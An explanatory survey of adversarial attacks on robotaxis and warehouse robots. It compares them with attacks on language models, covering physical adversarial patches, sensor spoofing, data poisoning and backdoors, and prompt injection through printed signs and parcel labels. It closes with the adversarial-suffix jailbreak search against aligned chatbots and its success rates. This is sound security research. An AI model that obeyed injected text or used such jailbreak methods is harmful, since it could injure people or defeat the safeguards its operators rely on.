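# Adversarial inputs and data poisoning in robotaxis and warehouse robots, compared with attacks on language models

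## How robotaxis and warehouse robots turn sensor data into motion

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. A mobile warehouse robot carries goods, or whole shelves of goods, around a storage building, usually alongside hundreds of similar machines. Robotaxis and a growing share of warehouse robots work out what is around them using machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. An attacker can deliberately cause these models to make errors by carefully crafting an input or tampering with the training examples. Researchers have demonstrated this on image classifiers for more than a decade, and more recently on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. When a model steers a two-tonne vehicle, its error can injure someone. Other sensors, software checks and brakes can prevent the injury,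 but how well they do so depends largely on how they are arranged.

Robotaxis and warehouse robots are both in wide commercial use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), and its service was open in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of China's Baidu, drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had a presence in 30 cities by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*, a news report on Baidu's results). Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot.

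### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead. The processing that leads from the car's sensors to its brakes is called the driving pipeline. Zoox (2026), an Amazon-owned robotaxi developer, divides its pipeline into five functions: localization (working out where the car is), perception, prediction, planning and control.

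A camera records light and colour. A lidar unit fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light covers the distance twice, so an echo from 25 metres away returns after about 167 billionths of a second, and many thousands of echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency also gives the speed at which an object is approaching. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the geometry of the scene, cameras supply meaning (the text on a sign, the colour of a traffic light), and radar supplies velocity and keeps working in rain, fog and dust. Combining these inputs into one estimate is called sensor fusion. Waymo also treats its detailed road map as an input, a record of what the street looked like before.

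A detection model then turns this data into a list of objects, each with a position, size, category and confidence score. The software discards objects whose score falls below a threshold. A tracker links the remaining objects from one frame to the next to estimate the pedestrian's path and speed. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they confirm an object, and they keep tracking a confirmed object for a short while if the detections stop. As a result, an error in a single frame rarely makes the system lose a real pedestrian or track one that isn't there.

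Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will go. According to The Robot Report, Zoox's system usually predicts about eight seconds ahead, recalculates every tenth of a second, and passes the planner several possible futures, each with a weight. The planner compares paths the car could take and picks one, in this case a hard stop. The controller converts that path into brake pressure and steering angle.

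A car travelling at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes bite and a deceleration $a$, stops in a distance of $vt + v^2/2a$. With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), it stops in about 14 metres, well short of the pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian for another 0.3 seconds, the car needs about 3 metres more and still stops in time. If it misses the pedestrian for another full second, the car needs more than 25 metres and hits them. Researchers who attack a detector usually report component-level success, the share of frames or trials in which the model errs. A collision is a system-level effect, and the same share of missed frames may or may not cause one, depending on when the misses occur and how long they last.

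Braking also changes what the sensors record next. The pedestrian grows more slowly in the image, and the angle shifts. Engineers call this a closed loop. Early errors can fade as the car gets closer and the view improves, or they can build up if a wrong swerve leads to a worse view. Waymo says that replaying recorded drives proved insufficient for its own testing because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car.

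Some developers add a separate safety check between planning and control. Zoox runs a collision check that uses separate perception and algorithms to judge whether the planned path is safe, and can intervene if it is not. Waymo has a validation layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's layer may be less independent than Zoox's check. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the main model also produces some of the signals that the validation layer uses, which suggests that the layer could miss an object if the main model's output omits it. Waymo has not published enough detail to show how much the layer depends on the main model.

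When no acceptable path remains or a component fails, the vehicle makes a safe stop. It enters a low-risk state, usually standing still, known in standards as a minimal risk condition. Zoox also employs remote staff who can suggest or approve a route when a car sends a help request, but they do not steer the car.

### From separate modules to one network

The pipeline above is modular, meaning that engineers build each stage separately and the stages pass along data a person can read, such as a list of objects. An end-to-end model replaces most of these stages with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to control commands. This network need not produce a list of objects at all. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace the industry's shift from modular towards end-to-end designs, and recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software are among their main cases.

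Tesla is the clearest example among current robotaxi operators. It uses an end-to-end network trained on video of human driving, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), and it relies on cameras alone. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk covered in Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026), "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." By July 2026 Tesla was introducing rides without a safety driver in six of its seven robotaxi areas, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). In December it announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the figure includes supervised driving.

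Elluswamy has described most rivals as modular and heavy on sensors, in remarks that Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises. That fits Zoox's five functions reasonably well. It fits Waymo less well. Waymo has replaced many small models with a few large ones, and its current model has three main parts:

- a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough for immediate reactions;
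- a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes in images and text, which handles rare scenes that need interpretation;
- a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path.

These parts pass each other embeddings, long lists of numbers that carry more information than a list of objects could. They are trained end to end, meaning that the error signal flows back through all of them. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues from this that the supposed difference between the two companies has mostly disappeared. Waymo still rejects what it calls pure end-to-end design, because it is hard to tell why such a system chose a given path. Its model therefore also outputs explicit objects and road features, which the validation layer can use while the car drives.

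Whether a design is called modular or end-to-end probably matters less to an attacker than whether it produces intermediate results that a separate check can inspect, and whether that check uses different data. In a modular system, an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to push a detection score below a threshold. In a pure end-to-end system there may be no such threshold, and a disturbance in the image can change the planned path directly. Whether that makes the attack easier or harder has to be tested.

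Language enters the system through the vision-language model (VLM). Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. The car has room to drive past, but the VLM contributes a signal that prompts it to reroute or turn around. In Waymo's experience, VLMs are too slow and too weak in spatial awareness to control the car by themselves, so they supply hints. Waymo's slides list text prompts among the model's inputs, alongside the three sensors.

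Robots in research laboratories, and some newer commercial ones, use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on robots that use large pretrained models, describes a robot's operation as a chain of functions. Perception turns the state of the world into an observation, $o_t = P(s_t)$. Planning takes the user's instruction $u$ and the observations so far and produces a plan, $p_t = G(u, o_{\le t})$. A policy turns the observations and plan into an action, $a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t)$, and lower-level control turns the action into motor commands that respect the limits of the joints. An LLM or VLM typically does the planning, $G$, while a VLA covers both $G$ and $\Pi$. A conventional driving pipeline takes no user instruction except a destination, so adding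 $u$ opens a route for attacks that work through words.

All these models keep learning from new data, which is supplied mostly automatically and in such volume that people can check only a small part of it. Waymo selects events from millions of miles of driving a week, labels them with software, retrains its models, and tests the result in simulation before release. Because its largest models are too big to run in a car, it trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. Baidu's simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, including artificial camera and lidar data, according to The Express Tribune.

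### A warehouse fleet

In a robotic warehouse, much of the decision-making happens outside the robots. A central fleet manager receives orders, assigns robots to jobs and reserves stretches of floor so that robots do not collide. A path planner works out the routes. Each robot only has to track its position, follow its route and avoid hitting things.

*Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon plans the movements of its warehouse robots. The robots lift shelves, which Amazon calls pods, and carry them to stations where people pick out the items. The pods stand in dense blocks, so the one needed is often behind others. The planner represents a block as a graph in which each storage place is a point and no two pods may share one. It then uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the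 lowest-scoring sequence of moves that frees the pod. The score is $\alpha n_{slide} + \beta n_{lift} + \gamma n_{dig}$, a weighted count of how often robots slide a pod to a neighbouring place, lift one, or send one to another block. A low $\gamma$ fills the travel lanes with robots carrying displaced pods, while a high $\gamma$ keeps the lanes clear but slows each extraction. In the paper's method, software continuously adjusts such settings in response to measured throughput. In simulations of floors with hundreds to more than a thousand robots, this raised throughput by 5.0% on average across different floors and fleet sizes, and by 8.4% when conditions changed during the shift.

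This planner works from a graph and from reports of where pods and robots are, not from camera images, so a misleading picture on a wall could affect it only through a robot's false report. It also forms its own closed loop, in which a changed setting takes about four minutes to affect throughput. False reports could plausibly congest a whole floor before anyone noticed, without causing any collisions.

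Some warehouse robots navigate by reading coded markers on the floor. Others compare laser or camera readings with a map, which they often build themselves by simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), mapping the space while tracking their own position in it. Cameras with learned detectors help newer robots tell people from pallets and steer around both.

Mobile robots that share the floor with people usually also carry a safety-rated laser scanner that works separately from the navigation system. The scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane near the floor, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and compares those distances with a stored protective zone, which is typically longer when the robot moves faster. If anything enters the zone, the scanner's output switches off, which cuts power to the drive motors and applies the brakes. The navigation computer cannot overrule the scanner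 in normal operation. The scanner contains no trained model and does not classify objects, so a printed pattern that stops a camera model from detecting a person does not change the measured distance to that person's leg. However, the flat beam passes under overhanging loads and does not detect what a robot arm higher up is doing. A robotaxi has no close equivalent, because a car that cut its power whenever anything came within stopping distance could not drive in a city.

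### What the attack terms mean

The oldest kind of attack is evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and gives it an adversarial input, one chosen to make it produce a wrong output. The usual example is a sticker pattern that makes a detector miss a stop sign. Formally, for a model $f$, an ordinary input $x$ and its correct answer $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the error $L(f(x+\delta), y)$ as large as possible, where $\delta$ is limited to changes the attacker can actually make. These may include any small change to any pixel of a digital image, but on a street they include only what somebody can print, paint, place or project. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. In sensor spoofing, the attacker interferes earlier by sending a false physical signal, such as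 laser light that a lidar unit registers as an echo, so the measurement is already wrong when the model receives it.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data before the machine is deployed, to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. For instance, the attacker might add pictures whose labels leave out cyclists, so that the detector learns to overlook them. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, where the model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when a trigger appears. A robot arm with a backdoor might sort parcels correctly until a particular object is on the table, then drop what it is holding. A company can also introduce a backdoor by building on a downloaded model that already contains one. Gong and colleagues distinguish this case from a tampered package of ordinary robot software, which can do as much harm but doesn't involve learning.

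Prompt injection and jailbreaks require a model that accepts language, so neither works on a detector that only draws boxes around pedestrians. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a warehouse robot that reads parcel labels might follow an instruction printed on one to take the parcel to a different exit. In a jailbreak, the person giving the instructions words them so that the model does something it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting a dangerous movement as a scene in a film. Gong and colleagues cite work in which researchers jailbroke a wheeled robot and a four-legged one.

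Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's internals and can calculate which change to each pixel would increase the error most. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on a similar model of their own and hope it also works on the target. In a gray-box attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the network's design without its trained values. Robotaxi companies do not publish their driving models, so an outsider normally starts with a black box and can see only how the car moves, which makes the attack harder.

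### An attacker chooses the case

Engineers have long analyzed random part failures, often by multiplying small probabilities. Suppose a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses are independent. Both then miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. That estimate does not apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds an object that both detectors overlook can put it in the road, where the chance that both miss it may be close to one.

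The same problem affects estimates based on how often situations occur. Zoox searches simulated scenes for the conditions most likely to produce a collision, then weights the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions to estimate the number of miles per collision, injury or death. This is sensible for accidents, but it gives almost no weight to a scene that has never occurred, and an attacker can stage such a scene repeatedly at a chosen time and junction. Zoox also tests rare scenes separately because it does not consider the rate sufficient alone. The cars in a fleet tend to run the same software, so an object that deceives one car will probably deceive the next one to pass.

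## Three views of how these attacks compare with attacks on language models

Researchers disagree about how attacks on robots and driverless cars compare with attacks on chatbots, partly because they compare different things. Some compare the harm a successful attack does and conclude that physical attacks are more serious. Others compare how hard it is to succeed and conclude that physical attacks are harder. In newer work, researchers compare the models themselves and argue that the difference is shrinking, because robots increasingly run on the same vision-language models as chatbots. These views are partly compatible, since an attack can be both harder to carry out and more harmful when it works. Few researchers hold only one of them, and some surveys include arguments for all three.

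### Greater harm

Somebody usually has to act on a jailbroken chatbot's text before anyone gets hurt. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, harmful output from a text-only model typically stays in the "information domain", while a robot's software turns the same output into movement. A jailbreak that produces unsafe text in a chatbot may make a robot pick the wrong target, leave its route or freeze. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) calls this the "text-to-action" shift.

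There is also little time to check a moving robot's actions. A chatbot company can hold back an answer for a second while a filter examines it, but a robotaxi at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in that second, and a collision can't be undone. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another, so a check made in advance may not hold by the time the robot moves. It also argues that a series of individually safe decisions can add up to an unsafe path.

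An attacker can target a robotaxi from public space, since putting an object beside a road takes no account or password. Chi, Msahli and colleagues write in their 2024 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, that defenders usually have the advantage in digital settings but struggle in physical ones, where attackers can place objects, paste up paper or arrange lighting.

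Finally, the vehicles or robots in a fleet share the same flaws. The security specialist Bruce Schneier describes the general problem in Schneier on Security's *Class Breaks* (2017). A burglar has to pick mechanical locks one at a time, but a flaw in an electronic hotel lock can let one key card open every lock of that design. He expects driverless cars to be "much safer than people-driven cars, until suddenly they're not."

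The fleet argument is weaker than it looks as a contrast with chatbots. Millions of people use the same chatbot model, and a working jailbreak spreads as text within minutes, whereas somebody has to print a deceptive sign and put it up at each junction. Schneier's examples depend on automation and action at a distance, which fits a remote break-in or a poisoned software update better than a sticker. Irreversible harm is not unique to robots either, since private messages that an assistant leaks after a prompt injection cannot be recovered. Sudden bodily injury seems to be a real difference, but it concerns the consequences of a successful attack rather than how often attacks succeed. Engineers can also limit a machine physically, as they do with a warehouse robot's laser scanner, and there is no close equivalent for text.

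### Greater difficulty

A chatbot receives exactly the characters the attacker typed, and if the attempt fails, the attacker can read the reply and try again. A printed pattern has to work despite distortion from the printer, the weather and the lens, and its size and angle change as the car approaches. Chi and colleagues stress the attacker's freedom in public space and count the sensors as an extra target, but they also describe two features of driving systems that make attacks harder. Cameras and lidar produce different kinds of data, so an example built against the model for one sensor will not mislead the model for the other. Most commercial driving models are also black boxes, while the best attack methods need access to a model's internals.

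The dispute over how much distance and angle matter began in July 2017 with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, by Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They altered pictures of stop signs by three standard methods, printed them, and photographed the prints from half a metre and from a metre and a half. From half a metre, YOLO, a widely used detector, found 29% of the signs altered by the strongest method and 65% of the unaltered ones. From a metre and a half it found 27% and 28%, so the alteration had almost no effect. Lu's group then made larger prints, though still smaller than a real sign, attached them to a stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognized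 it in all the rest, and the group attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary error rate.

They concluded that a car could recognize the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They also asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints, and wrote that if nobody could, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact."

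The title claimed more than the experiment could support. None of the three methods was designed to produce patterns that keep working when the viewpoint changes, so the test mostly showed how attacks perform when the attacker ignores that problem. One exception in the group's own data was a coarser pattern, aimed at a sign classifier, which worked better from further away.

OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) conceded that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging one of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. He then optimized the image against many randomly resized, rotated and shifted copies at once, and the classifier kept labelling the cat a desktop computer under all those changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*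 (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) sets out the general method. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to a real stop sign, using stickers that made a classifier misread it in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving vehicle, so a majority vote across the frames would also give the wrong answer.

Lu's group objected, with good reason, that a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a car has to find the sign first. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they showed that two standard detectors still recognized the stickered signs, and wrote that there was not yet evidence of patterns that could fool a detector across distances and angles. Two months later, three of them produced such patterns in *Adversarial Examples that Fool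 Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They found that a tiny change is enough to fool a detector on a single image, but that a pattern has to be large and obvious to keep working as a car approaches. They printed three of these patterns and drove past them. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The most extreme was more effective, though they thought poor contrast with a tree behind the sign might have helped.

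In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues hid a stop sign from the YOLO detector in 63.5% of outdoor frames with stickers and in 72.5% with a full poster (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*). *ShapeShifter*, published the same year, fooled another detector with patterns on a stop sign. A person would probably notice the patterns but would still recognize the sign.

So changing viewpoints do not defeat these attacks in general, and Lu's first paper was wrong on that point. It is less clear whether a car would drive through the junction. Eykholt and colleagues tested at distances up to 30 feet, about 9 metres, and left moving vehicles as an open question. Even an emergency stop from 40 km/h takes about 14 metres, so a car would have to react to the sign before it entered the range they tested. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023),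 by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of California, Irvine, found that none of the published attacks it examined made a simulated car run a stop sign. The group then designed a stronger attack that raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. Their work supports the claim that physical attacks are difficult, but it also suggests that part of the difficulty came from attackers optimizing for the wrong thing.

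### What a real attacker would do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticized the stop-sign scenario for a different reason. They pointed out that someone who wanted cars to crash at a junction could cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning, and they work from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so developers have to build cars that cope with missing and false signs anyway.

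Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised the research on defences. In well over fifty papers they found roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to keep the change imperceptible, but could not find a compelling one. In their examples of real attacks, spammers write a message from scratch, and people who pirate a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen. They therefore wanted researchers to start from a plausible attacker and to state that attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and whether the defender can respond.

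This supports the view that adversarial patterns are an unlikely weapon against cars, but it is not evidence that the cars are safe, because an attacker who can make large, visible changes has more options than one limited to invisible changes. The same test gives a different result for chatbots, which Gilmer and colleagues did not discuss. Clever wording is often the easiest way to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot, whereas an adversarial pattern aimed at a car competes with simpler methods, such as using a bag.

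The comparison with the bag has limits. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. A fallen sign also endangers human drivers, so somebody will probably report it, while a pattern that only machines misread could stay up for weeks. A car with a detailed map may also stop at a junction where the sign is missing, although the map would also help against a sticker.

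An attacker who only wants disruption may not need to alter anything on the street. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) describes a stunt that involved no adversarial input.

### Shared models

Lu's patterns failed because they consisted of fine visual detail, which blurs with distance. Written words hold up much better because people design signs to be legible from far away, at an angle and in poor light. An instruction on a board therefore works in conditions where the early stop-sign patterns failed, provided the machine has a model that reads it and acts on it.

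Alvaro Cardenas, a computer scientist interviewed in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, expects vision-language models "to play a major role in future embodied AI systems", meaning AI that controls a physical machine. He co-wrote *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which moved prompt injection from the chat window to printed signs and concluded that defences must go beyond traditional adversarial robustness. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) extended jailbreaks from chatbots to robots and found that the risks "extend far beyond text generation". Liu and colleagues describe the underlying change as a change in authority. Once a robot's model reads scene text, stored memories or messages from other robots, whoever controls that material may be able to control the robot's movement without breaking into a motor controller.

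However, a language model's weaknesses can change when it controls a robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reports that early improvised jailbreaks often produced no physical action, and that more systematic methods need a lot of computation and significant access to the target model. In other cases, the robot is more vulnerable than a chatbot. Ma and colleagues include attacks in which the model's wording is safe but the resulting action is not. They argue that neither language-model flaws nor the classical flaws of computer-controlled machinery explain many of the failures in such systems. A robot arm told to "move quickly" can interpret the words correctly and still use too much force, because the instruction contains nothing about friction or grip. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) criticizes discussions of robot security for focusing overwhelmingly on prompts and jailbreaks, and lists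 ten weaknesses across the wider system, including its firmware.

The convergence is also uneven. Waymo's vision-language model only supplies hints, and Amazon's shelf planner reads no text. The claim best fits research robots and the newest commercial ones. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks, mostly on systems built around such models, but they warn that the number of papers measures research attention, not danger.

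### Questions that divide the views

The difficulty of making a deceptive input depends largely on whether the attacker needs the target's own model. Eykholt and colleagues' poster hid a stop sign from YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor frames, and from a second detector, which it was not designed to fool, in 40.2%. If patterns transfer from public models to commercial ones even that well, robotaxi companies get limited protection from keeping their models secret. Their protection then depends heavily on whether the sensors check each other. A single object that deceived both camera and lidar would remove one of the main reasons to think physical attacks are difficult.

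A chatbot's wrong output is often the harm itself, whereas in a car, tracking, planning and braking come between a wrong detection and an injury. The two sides disagree about how often an error affects the way the car drives. They also disagree about whether simpler attacks are enough. If an attacker can succeed with a bag or a fake ride order, the difficulty of making adversarial patterns is a poor measure of how exposed the machines are.

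Poisoning a robotaxi's training data should be harder than poisoning a chatbot's, because a robotaxi company gathers much of its data with its own cars, whereas anyone can publish text that a chatbot company may later collect. But an attacker can stage scenes for those cars to record, and a robot maker that starts from a downloaded model takes on whatever that model has already learned, including anything from poisoned data.

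If a language model only advises the machine, other software can ignore a bad suggestion. But if the model chooses the machine's movements and nothing independent checks them, an attacker may need only legible words to injure someone.

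## Adversarial objects and adversarial text: how each is made

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image model fail if there are very many of them and they all push the model's output the same way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using a simple model that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

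Suppose such a model scores a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and reports a pedestrian when the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. By darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights, the attacker lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 at every pixel, or by 1.0 in total. A picture that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the model no longer reports the pedestrian. Random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

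In general, with $n$ pixels, weights of size $m$ and a change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the attack moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$ and random noise by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The attack is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as strong as noise, a factor of 100 here and about 1,400 for a two-megapixel camera. This is why a model can cope with rain, grain and dirt on the lens but still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

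A neural network has no single fixed weight per pixel, so a white-box attacker uses the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each pixel. Goodfellow's group shifted every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the error: $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. The method takes one calculation. For a simple model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change was visible but left the digits readable. Training a network on noisy pictures hardly helped, as it still misread at least 86% of the attack images, while a network trained on attack images misread 18%.

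The linear sum gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect but doesn't fully explain it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around a given picture and found it false. The network's response is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one.

In one test of driving software, deliberate attacks caused much larger errors than random noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered recorded video for OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, changing only the part of each frame that showed the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimated distance by 0.30 metres on average. The one-step gradient method shifted it by 18 metres, and a method that repeats the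 step many times shifted it by 34 metres. In their stop-sign test, however, noise lowered a YOLO detector's score about as much as the one-step method did, and the repeated method, normally the strongest, did little damage.

### Patterns that survive the street

Chen's group edited video files, which somebody at the roadside can't do. The faint changes that work in a file also tend to vanish on the way through a lens, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*. The attacker therefore needs a visible pattern, and looks for the one with the highest average error over many views, as Athalye did with his picture of a cat:

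$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,L\big(f(t(x, M\delta)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $t$ is one set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light level, and $T$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects. The mask $M$ confines the pattern to a surface the attacker can reach. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the patterns a printer can reproduce.

Eykholt and colleagues used a version of this objective for their stop-sign stickers. They minimized the error relative to one chosen wrong answer, a 45 mph speed limit, and added a penalty for colours that printers reproduce badly. They also used photographs of real signs taken under different conditions, because simulated views can miss physical effects. In the laboratory, the best sticker layout produced the speed-limit answer from all 15 camera positions, up to 40 feet (12 metres) away. A layout that imitated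 graffiti lettering produced it from two-thirds of the positions.

Those figures, and the 84.8% of frames from a moving car, depend on conditions that favored the attack. The group had built the classifier itself, drove at no more than 20 mph, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When the crops were partly random, the classifier gave a wrong answer in 90% of cases and the group's intended wrong answer in about 70%.

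A sign attack has to make the model repeat the same mistake for a second or two. Steering is harder to attack, because each error moves the car and changes what the camera sees. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks on lane centring, the driver-assistance function that keeps a car between the lane lines, using a pattern that resembled a dirty repair patch on the road. The software limits how quickly the steering can turn, so at 72 km/h a fully successful attack on one frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, and the car has to drift 0.735 metres to leave a motorway lane. The researchers therefore included a model of the car's motion when searching for a pattern, so that each later frame showed the road as the camera would see it from the car's new position.

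In 80 simulated scenarios based on recorded drives, the patch made OpenPilot's lane centring steer the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time. This took 0.9 seconds on average, while a typical driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react. The attacker had complete knowledge of the system. In a test with a real car, the group injected a recorded attack into the software instead of laying a patch on the road, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten runs. The attack targeted a camera-based lane finder, so the result does not apply directly to a robotaxi that also locates itself with lidar and a map.

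### Recent posters and camouflage

Early patterns often worked only on the model they were made for. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this for an older appearing attack that adjusts pixels one by one. In simulated scenes, it deceived its target detector in 98.6% of cases, but it deceived six other detectors in only 0.5% to 6.7% of cases and a seventh in 20.4%.

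The DiffSign attack adjusts the inputs of an image generator until it produces an image that a detector mistakes for a road sign but a person sees as a logo or street art. Images built to fool one detector had an average success rate of 82.7% across eight detectors in the same simulated scenes, though only 42% on the most resistant. The researchers then printed 60-centimetre posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, in sun, cloud and darkness. Detectors reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. At night, the rate fell to 47.8% for the false stop sign but stayed above 96% for the false speed limit sign.

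Whole-car camouflage is a hiding attack on a more modern target. Many camera-based driving systems merge images from several cameras into one grid showing the scene from above, called a bird's-eye view, and use it to detect objects in three dimensions. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, simulated each scene with and without a car, then adjusted the car's paint to make the two grids resemble each other. Comparing the whole grids barely worked, because the car fills only about 3% of the area and the rest outweighed it in the comparison. Comparing only the area around the car worked much better. The detector's accuracy score for cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191.

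The effect depended heavily on position. From one angle, the score fell almost to zero at 40 metres but was 0.641 at 15 metres, where the camouflage did not prevent detection.

Lyu's group also printed the camouflage, stuck it to a full-size Audi, and photographed the car with a rig of six cameras. The detector the camouflage was designed to fool missed the car in 49.6% of the cases where it had found the same car in normal paint. Three other detectors missed it in 51.2% on average. The best earlier camouflage reached 30% on the first detector. The miss rates were lower than the simulation suggested, which the researchers attribute partly to lighting and to how the print deformed over the bodywork. The detectors used only cameras, and none was driving a vehicle. This is still considerably stronger evidence than the printed stop signs of 2017, because it involves a real car, several viewpoints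 and detectors the camouflage was not designed to fool.

### Searching for words

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands. An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, and can only replace it with another token. The gradient still indicates how to change the input, but usually no token matches that change. For years, this caused most attempts to attack chatbots automatically to fail.

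Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made such a search work reliably. They appended a short string of tokens to a request the model would normally refuse, and searched for the string most likely to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. If $x$ is the full prompt and $z$ is the agreeing opening, the search minimizes $-\log p(z \mid x)$. At each step, the program uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for every position in the string, tries a sample of them on the model, and keeps the best single swap.

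On Vicuna, an open chatbot model, the search produced the exact target harmful text in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for an older search. The resulting strings also worked on commercial chatbots that the group could not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, which may explain part of the difference.

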